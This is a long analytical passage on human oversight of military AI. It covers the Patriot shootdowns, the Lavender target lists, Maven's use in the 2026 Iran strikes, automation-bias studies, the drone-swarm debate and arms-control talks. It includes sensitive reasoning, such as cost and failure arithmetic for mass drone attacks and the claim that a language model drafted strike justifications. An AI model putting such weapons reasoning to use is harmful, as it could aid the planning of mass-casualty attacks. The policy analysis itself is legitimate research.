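The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of these flights, only about one in 20,000, but they made up 18 per cent of its eleven engagements. When real targets are this rare, even a very low rate of false alarms produces a large share of wrong shots.

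The Board described the operating rules as largely automatic and said that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". That approach suits a heavy missile attack, in which people could not keep up, but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. The British inquiry similarly found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. That is more worrying than a finding of negligence, because other crews would have followed the same rules.

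Hawley calls a complex automated system with a badly trained crew a "de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control. He had warned the army about this in a 1992 paper, after reports of near misses in the first Gulf War, but the army cut training and used less experienced crews. He describes the shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but they don't meet Perrow's later, stricter definition, because the army had ignored warnings. The Board says the identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises.

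After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this effectively removed Patriot from the fight, because a ballistic missile can land before a crew gets permission to fire. The army later added more oversight and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but by 2017 it had not lengthened the training much. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

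### Lavender and the 37,000 names

A faster display or a better-trained crew does not help much when there are thousands of decisions to make. The best-known account of this problem is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It relies on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

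The officers described Lavender as a machine-learning system that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned from data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit describes a similar system and suggests signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones every few months. At its peak, the officers said, Lavender marked 37,000 people. The number depended on the army's cutoff score, which one officer said the army lowered on days when targets ran short.

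About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The officers said the army then let them adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly confirming that the target was a man. He said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from serving as a stamp of approval.

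If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people who were not militants. Even if the officers' account is accurate, the real figure is uncertain, because a 10 per cent error rate in a random sample of 300 is consistent with a true rate between roughly 7 and 13 per cent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. Lowering the score needed to mark somebody would probably have raised the error rate.

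Many of these errors would have shared a cause. Among those wrongly marked, the officers mentioned police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, as well as militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's old phone. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. A single labelling choice like this can put everyone in an occupation at risk. An officer who looks at one file at a time for 20 seconds is unlikely to notice the pattern, and checking that the target is male does not catch any of the men marked by mistake.

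### Israel's denial

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. IDF (2024), a longer description that the military updated in October 2026, sets out three human steps: an analyst independently examines the evidence and identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander assesses the likely harm to civilians and decides whether to strike. The military says a person's presence in Lavender can never be the only basis for an attack. It makes the same point about Habsora, or "the Gospel", which suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate. It also told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that such tools had reduced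 harm to civilians.

Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with the denial. In a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, an Israeli colonel described software that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, with a threshold for attack. But he did not call it Lavender, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

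Both accounts may be partly true, because one describes what the procedures require and the other describes what six officers say happened under pressure. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that such lists could be a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine, if enough analysts investigated each name. The military's description gives no figures for how long analysts spend on each name or how many names they reject, which would help most in deciding between the accounts.

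### What is left of the reviewer's time

The time available to review each recommendation is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of recommendations. If an army has 20 reviewers who each work eight hours a day, they have 160 hours a day in total, so the time for each target falls as the army's software produces more targets.

| Recommendations a day | Time for each | Reviewers needed to give each one an hour |
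|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 hours | 2 |
| 100 | 96 minutes | 13 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 minutes | 125 |
| 10,000 | 58 seconds | 1,250 |
| 28,800 | 20 seconds | 3,600 |

The number of wrongly approved targets can grow faster than the target list. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have an hour and a half for each recommendation but only 10 per cent when they have a minute. With 100 recommendations and the longer review, 2 of the 10 errors get through. With 10,000 recommendations and the shorter review, 900 of the 1,000 errors get through. The list is 100 times as long but contains 450 times as many wrongly approved targets, although the software is as accurate as before. The catch rates are invented, but people generally catch fewer errors when they are hurried.

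At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A hundred analysts spending an hour on each name would need 46 working days, which is feasible. If each name took a full working day, closer to the lengthy process that the officers said the army had once used for senior commanders, the analysts would need 370 working days. One officer defended the shortcut by saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. That argument depends on how much a junior militant's death is worth to the army, since it could have attacked fewer people instead.

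### Target lists in the war with Iran

The United States used AI to help choose targets in its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The main program, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps match weapons to targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. According to Air Force Times, Maven used Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. A lawyer who starts from such a draft may check its reasoning without learning whether its facts are out of date.

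American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. These figures don't show how long anyone spent on a target, since many people worked in parallel and could have checked fixed buildings long before the war.

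On the first day a strike destroyed a primary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The school stood on land that had been part of a naval base, and Central Command had reportedly used old intelligence that didn't show the school. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably a familiar kind of human error rather than new technology. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Newer satellite pictures showed a wall separating the school from the base and another entrance, but a reviewer who saw only the old intelligence would have had little reason to doubt the target.

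The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report that staff ignored repeated warnings, built into the targeting software, to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried the bad intelligence into a decision faster, with fewer chances to check it, though AI did not necessarily create that intelligence. This is plausible, but the military has bombed wrong buildings from old maps without AI, and the public evidence is not enough to show whether a slower process would have saved the school.

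In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the software was introduced, but the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the timing alone does not show that the software was responsible. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. A commander ordered an attack on the vehicle, which killed two men and severed a third man's arm. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, but the American military rejected this claim. Maven had probably detected the vehicle correctly, but the commander still had to judge who was inside.

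By September 2026, witnesses were telling Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions, because AI gives them less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Experiments on automation bias

War records seldom show what a reviewer would have decided without the machine, but experiments can. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew a lot. Harder tasks and praise for the adviser's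 competence also affected how readily people switched.

This result supports Hawley's point about training, since a short course might teach an operator just enough to be overconfident in the machine. But the participants were members of the public who were in no danger, had no commanding officer, and could not kill anyone by making a mistake. Soldiers might be more careful, or more inclined to follow the system's recommendation.

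Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
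| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally good when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that measured only their usual accuracy would have missed the difference between them. Even the most experienced group, trained specialists doing their own job, got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Rare errors are even harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a particular object missed it 7 per cent of the time when it was in half of the pictures, but 30 per cent of the time when it was in only one in a hundred. If the same holds for people reviewing a targeting system's output, making the system more accurate will make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

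### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software used by governments. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they defer to the software's bad advice and often override its good advice. Green also argues that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. Agencies can then introduce software they would otherwise have to justify, and the person overseeing it is blamed when something goes wrong.

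The F/A-18 case fits the second flaw closely. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers readied, because he failed to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

Green would require an agency to show that using the software is appropriate at all, and that its proposed form of oversight works in tests, before the public or its representatives approved it. This is a demanding standard. An army could run the trials in peacetime, as it does with its weapons, though during a war it would say that it cannot wait for trials or publish them.

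### When people do catch errors

People can still be a useful check on these systems. In the Lavender case, the reported 10 per cent error rate came from staff who examined a sample of names by hand. Given enough time and access to the intelligence, they could tell which names were wrong. The officers complained that the army then stopped asking for these checks.

A better documented example comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer's risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overruling the computer required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's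 account, whereas the Patriot crew, cut off from headquarters, had little other information to check their system against.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they have information the software lacks, such as what a building looks like this month.

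Trusting the machine less is not always safer. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the Patriot cases alongside Iran Air Flight 655. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members, under great stress, reported that it was descending to attack.

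### Conditions for an approval that means something

The most basic condition is time. An army could set a minimum time for each review and limit the list to the number of targets its reviewers could cover. With the 20 reviewers above and an hour for each target, the limit would be 160 targets a day. The army would lose some of the speed for which it bought the software, and a rival that accepted more mistakes could move faster.

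A minimum time makes no sense against a ballistic missile. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack would overwhelm people and that automatic fire is then necessary. In such cases, the useful human decisions come earlier. Before the war, somebody could have narrowed Patriot's criteria to the missiles Iraq had, and set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended. These measures, like pre-trade limits on a stock exchange, still work when nobody has time to review each decision.

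Reviewers also need information that the software did not supply. *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, found that wrong advice led to worse judgements when people saw it before forming their own view than when they saw it afterwards. An analyst could therefore study the evidence and record a view before seeing the score. This takes longer, which is another reason to keep the list short.

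Reviewers also need real authority to refuse. One of the Israeli officers recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and an analyst in that position may reasonably expect trouble for rejecting half of them. Rejecting a target is easier when it takes no more paperwork than approving one, and when the reviewer does not report to the person waiting for the strike.

Outsiders can use rejection rates to test whether human approval is catching errors. If one name in ten is wrong and a reviewer rejects only one in 200, the reviewer is catching at most 5 per cent of the errors. A rejection rate of one in ten is weaker evidence of careful review, because somebody who rejected a tenth of the names at random would still miss about 90 per cent of the errors. Auditors could measure performance more directly by planting known mistakes in the list and withdrawing them before anybody could act on them.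 Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, by adding false images of weapons to X-ray pictures. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the auditors can estimate that the reviewer catches roughly 80 per cent of real ones.

A US Senate committee has approved a text that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A wrong target that a reviewer rejects in time would ordinarily count as a near miss. If the armed forces had to record each of these, and how many recommendations they had reviewed, Congress could see whether reviewers were stopping any wrong targets.

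## Autonomous drones and the attempt to regulate them

An army that needs a person to approve every attack can attack only as fast as its people can work. Autonomous weapons remove that limit because, once activated, they can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Supporters of a ban fear that this will turn small drones into weapons of mass destruction. Sceptics reply that the danger also depends on who builds the drones, how far they can fly and how well people can defend against them.

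### Numbers without pilots

Russell (2022), a Berkeley computer scientist who has campaigned for a treaty for about a decade, compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. Somebody writes the program and starts it, but it then chooses moves in positions that nobody has seen before.

Russell's main argument is that autonomy allows larger attacks. A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot throughout its flight, so a force with 1,000 pilots can have at most 1,000 such drones attacking at once. Without pilots, the size of an attack depends only on how many drones the attacker can afford, transport and launch. Russell also expects autonomy to make weapons smaller and cheaper, and speculates that a shipping container could one day hold a million of them, which would let a few people kill as many as a nuclear weapon does. He adds that a war fought with such weapons could grow from ten deaths to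 100,000 without crossing any obvious threshold, whereas everybody would notice the first nuclear explosion.

In an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell compares autonomous drones to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each one. He grants that autonomy adds little to a small attack, since a group with a few dozen drones may as well fly them itself, and human pilots were still better at it in 2017. Autonomy becomes necessary only when an attack uses tens of thousands of drones.

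Russell also thinks these weapons could be dangerous even if they often failed. A self-driving car must almost never make a mistake, but an army might accept a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time and send three instead of one. If the three failed independently, at least one would work 99.2 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2³). Correlated failures would help the people under attack. A decoy that fools one drone may also fool the other two, and the chance that at least one works would then stay close to 80 per cent.

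### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Russell made his case to the public in *Slaughterbots*, a short film released in November 2017 during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In the film, a company director demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills. Unidentified attackers then use swarms of these drones against politicians and students. Russell told Crowder that he wanted to correct a misunderstanding. A senior American defence official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world, but this had never been his concern.

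Paul Scharre, a former soldier who had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on such weapons, answered a month later. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by the think tank where he works, calls the film effective propaganda but a failed argument for a ban. Scharre agreed that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an opinion piece that takes his side, quotes the four assumptions he rejected:

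- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There is no effective defence against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to fanciful. He wrote that armies were already working on ways to shoot down, jam and net small drones, and that even chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He accepted that nobody could stop terrorists from building crude autonomous weapons out of hobby drones, but he considered that a much smaller danger.

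Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and two colleagues replied. Their central claim, quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), was that a few people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of autonomous weapons, which they considered a logical consequence of autonomy. According to Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they also argued that countries may have good reasons to build large drone armies, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain many drones and coordinate an attack. As evidence of mass production, they cited the Switchblade, an American drone. But Turchin gives its weight as 2.7 kilograms, many times that of the drone in the film, and a soldier steers it.

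In a last contribution, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that armed groups would launch more, larger and increasingly autonomous drone attacks. He cited a recent attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria, but he did not expect such groups to cause mass destruction. An extract published by CNAS (2018) attributes the disagreement as much to politics and how institutions react to technology as to engineering.

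Both sides overstated their case. Autonomy means that the number of pilots no longer limits an attack, but factories, transport, range and defences still do, so "essentially unlimited" is too strong. Chicken wire can protect a window but not people outdoors. Russell was more persuasive when asked about defensive swarms, replying that a defender would need them ready almost everywhere an attack might come, because the attacker can choose one place.

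### How many drones would a global catastrophe take?

Turchin tries to quantify the most extreme case, in which drones kill everyone on Earth. He starts with a deliberately simple model that ignores defences and motives. It rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and assumes that each drone destroys itself and kills one person. The total cost is the population multiplied by the number of drones needed per death and the price of a drone.

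His starting price is $30, which bought a small camera drone in 2018. The table adds $500, the price that Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gives for an attack drone of the kind used in Ukraine. It also adds a case in which three quarters of the drones fail to arrive, which Choussat reports for some current types.

| Price of one drone | Cost if every drone succeeds | Cost if one in four succeeds |
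|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5 trillion | $20 trillion |
| $30 | $300 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $10 | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| $1 | $10 billion | $40 billion |

Turchin thinks a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, so the price of each drone would have to fall to about $10, and perhaps below $1. He expects mass production to lower the price. Under a standard cost model, making a thousand times as many drones cuts the price of each by a factor of seven, or about 18 per cent for every doubling. A $10 drone would then cost about $1.40.

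He sets other conditions besides price. A small battery-powered drone flies for about ten minutes and covers 1 or 2 kilometres, but a global threat would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres or other vehicles to carry the drones. Ten billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh a million tonnes. The drones would also have to get past defences, and somebody would have to build them for use against civilians. Finally, machines far more intelligent than people would have to arrive several years later than cheap autonomous drones, or those machines would be the greater danger. Rapid progress in general-purpose AI since 2018 has made such a delay less likely.

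Turchin puts the chance that drone swarms alone cause human extinction at about 1 per cent, a figure based on his judgement rather than his model. He thinks it much more likely that drones would contribute to a collapse of civilisation during a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. In a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke also consider what might prevent or discourage the use of swarms on this scale.

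None of this refutes Russell's argument, which requires only that a weapon could kill very many people, not everyone. A much smaller catastrophe would take far fewer drones, and they would not need global range.

### Drones in Ukraine in 2026

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of cheap drones used in great numbers. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put their share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent in September 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Ukraine allocated about €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026. That is about €3,300 each, so the total must include many larger models as well as the $500 kind.

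Governments have therefore mass-produced lethal drones, as Russell's side expected, but they use them mainly against other armies and mostly with human pilots. Ukraine's nine million drones a year is about 25,000 a day. If each pilot could fly four a day, a modest figure invented for illustration, about 6,200 pilots on duty could use them all. To launch a whole month's supply at the same moment, Ukraine would need 750,000 pilots. A shortage of pilots therefore limits how many drones an army can launch at once, even if it can use millions over a year, and autonomy would remove that limit.

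According to Choussat, a person usually steers a small attack drone by radio or through a thin optical cable that unwinds behind it, and software takes over only for the final approach. People are still better than software at telling a camouflaged ally from an enemy and at finding the weak points of an armoured vehicle.

Kryzhanivska reports in her 5 December edition that Russia struck Kyiv three days earlier with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Russia has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites, and some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, though this does not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. These systems use cheap, widely sold parts, including a computer board that costs about $100. A Ukrainian analyst she cites believes that Russia is using daytime attacks on Kyiv to train and adjust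 them.

The use of ground robots is also growing quickly. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reports that Ukraine's monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to more than 30,000 in October. The missions include carrying supplies and evacuating people. The count does not distinguish robots steered by a person from those that steer themselves.

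### What still limits them

Small drones still have limited range and payload. Choussat says that one carrying explosives usually flies for about 15 minutes, although an optical cable can reach up to 40 kilometres. A Ukrainian officer cited by Kryzhanivska says that light medium-range drones, with warheads of up to 5 kilograms, can no longer disrupt supply lines, and that armies now use either short-range drones or ones with warheads of at least 20 kilograms. This is evidence against the idea that miniature drones will replace larger weapons, but it is less reassuring about attacks on civilians, who are far less protected than soldiers.

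Radio jamming has been the most important defence against piloted drones, because it cuts the link between pilot and drone. It also gives both armies a strong reason to develop drones that make their own decisions, since these have no link to cut.

Drones depend on suppliers too. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic components in one new Russian model. Export controls might slow its production, but Russia has managed to buy these parts despite sanctions. In November 2026, one supplier's change of settings caused a correlated failure across a whole front in Ukraine. New speed restrictions on Starshield, an American military satellite service, disrupted Ukrainian forces that hunt Russian drones. Kryzhanivska writes that after three days every mission that used the service had reportedly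 failed.

Active defences stop many drones but not all. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that his forces were shooting down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones, but he called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

An 80 per cent success rate against 100 drones could mean that the defenders can stop four in five however many arrive, or that they have only enough interceptors and crews to stop 80 in one wave. In a hypothetical wave of 200, 40 drones would get through in the first case and 120 in the second.

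| Drones in one wave | Get through if the defence always stops 80 per cent | Get through if it can stop at most 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 920 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 9,920 |

Real defences lie somewhere between these cases, but crews and ammunition run out, just as Waymo's remote assistants could not answer every car at once. Russell's argument is strongest here, because launching many drones together can defeat a defence that copes well with the same number spread over a month.

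So far the war in Ukraine supports Scharre's view that defences exist and that a battlefield weapon is different from a weapon of mass destruction. It also supports Russell's view of mass production and of how quickly armies adopt autonomy when it helps them. Nobody has yet launched the attack Russell fears, in which very large numbers of small autonomous drones hunt people across a city. But Choussat points out that choosing targets indiscriminately is easier than fighting an army, so the technical problems that still require human pilots in Ukraine would not necessarily protect civilians elsewhere.

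### Flash war

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "flash war", in which automated forces strike back at each other before anyone can stop them. The danger comes more from the speed of these forces than from their numbers. Scharre, who dismissed *Slaughterbots*, takes it seriously. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he starts with air defences such as Patriot, which have automatic modes. He expects automated fighting to spread over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side react to one another along an entire front. Commanders might then resemble coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but not to intervene in each exchange.

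Competition could push armies to hand decisions to machines even if they dislike doing so. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. Fighting between such machines could be harder to stop than the stock market crash of 2010, because no body can halt two armies together as an exchange can halt all its traders.

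Escalation depends on the size of each reply as well as its speed. Suppose each side automatically answers an attack within a minute, while its leaders need ten minutes to intervene. If every reply is 80 per cent as large as the attack before it, an opening strike with 10 drones leads to about 50 drones in total before the exchange dies out. If every reply is 50 per cent larger, the tenth reply involves 577 drones. The numbers are invented, but they suggest a safeguard that doesn't need a fast human decision. An army could let its machines shoot down incoming weapons automatically but require a person to order any attack on the other side's territory or troops.

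There are several reasons to doubt that a flash war will happen soon. Computers trade shares in thousandths of a second, whereas drones need minutes to reach a target and armies need much longer to replace lost drones. Scharre himself says that armed forces tend to adopt new methods cautiously, that American officers strongly favour human control, and that people are still better at many decisions in war. He also accepts that automation could sometimes slow a crisis down, for example by detecting a missile launch sooner and giving leaders more time to think.

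Scharre had argued that a machine in Stanislav Petrov's place in 1983 would have followed its program, and that only a person can sensibly obey an order such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war". His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, also objected that modern language models seem able to weigh the stakes and could be trained to be cautious. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with older, rule-based systems. But a cautious model may lose to a faster and more aggressive one, so the competitive pressure would remain.

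The war in Ukraine offers little evidence about whether autonomous drones would set off a runaway exchange of attacks. Ukraine's drones have not, but people still fly most of them, and Ukraine and Russia were already at war. The danger is greater on a tense border between countries at peace, where a false alarm could start the fighting. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, an essay about autonomous weapons, argues that the harm from a higher chance of war would far outweigh the soldiers' lives saved by sending machines. That conclusion depends on how much the chance of war would rise, which nobody has measured.

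### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (original version, quoted in Crowder), but it does not ban them or require a human in the loop. The revision kept the "appropriate levels" standard without saying how much judgement is appropriate. An officer who decides when and where to release an autonomous weapon could meet that standard without seeing any of the individual targets.

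The directive requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive them. Certain defensive systems that people supervise, such as those that protect a ship from a sudden missile attack, are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for an urgent military need.

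These are useful checks against badly designed weapons, but they do not limit how many weapons the armed forces may buy or launch. The directive is also only department policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. In Ukraine, for example, some drones have a pilot who picks a tank and software that steers the drone into it. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous and is normally exempt from the senior review. If the software is allowed to choose another tank when the first one disappears, the drone is much closer to full autonomy, although it may look the same and the change may need only a software update.

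American policy in 2026 has mostly favoured faster adoption. In June President Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies to speed up their use of AI, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new autonomous warfare command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The Senate committee's proposal to record failures and near misses, which the Arms Control Association reported, is a partial exception.

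### Nuclear weapons and the statement of 2024

The United States and China have agreed on one narrow principle, that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The principle addresses the worst version of a flash war, in which a machine launches nuclear missiles after a false alarm.

The statement is a political commitment without inspections or penalties. It covers the final decision but not the warnings and advice that leaders receive beforehand. A president with six minutes to act on a computer's warning is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that had one minute. Maas and colleagues identify six ways in which AI in, around or directed against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. The statement also leaves out conventional weapons, so automated drones could still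 start a war that later became nuclear.

### The night the word "negotiate" disappeared

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026.

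Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal shrank over five days.

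| Stage | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", with "instrument" as a possible substitute for "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
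| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused the word "negotiate" and objected to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates heard that Russian representatives had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The final text gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. After that, the parties will decide whether it should be binding.

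Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward after more than a decade of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group must now produce a text rather than just keep talking, but any party, including Russia or the United States, can still prevent that text from becoming law.

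### Reasons for and against a treaty

Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Those laws require a commander to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the Red Cross wants new rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Some supporters also think it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person, or worry that nobody would be accountable for its mistakes. Russell appeals more to countries' self-interest. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that cheap weapons of mass destruction would make the United States less secure. Russell thinks the same reasoning applies to small autonomous drones, because powerful countries have the most to lose if anyone can buy a large arsenal.

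In Geneva, the United States preferred voluntary norms to a binding treaty. American and British diplomats had argued at earlier meetings that automated targeting can be faster and more precise, and so reduce the risk to civilians. Russia says that existing law already covers these weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. Russell suspects that the Americans and British also want to stay ahead of enemies who might build such weapons anyway.

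The argument that more precise weapons would spare civilians is serious, but it concerns deaths per attack, not total deaths. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths in an average strike but armies carried out ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians would die. Russell similarly warns that the promised benefit assumes armies will use these weapons much as they now use piloted drones.

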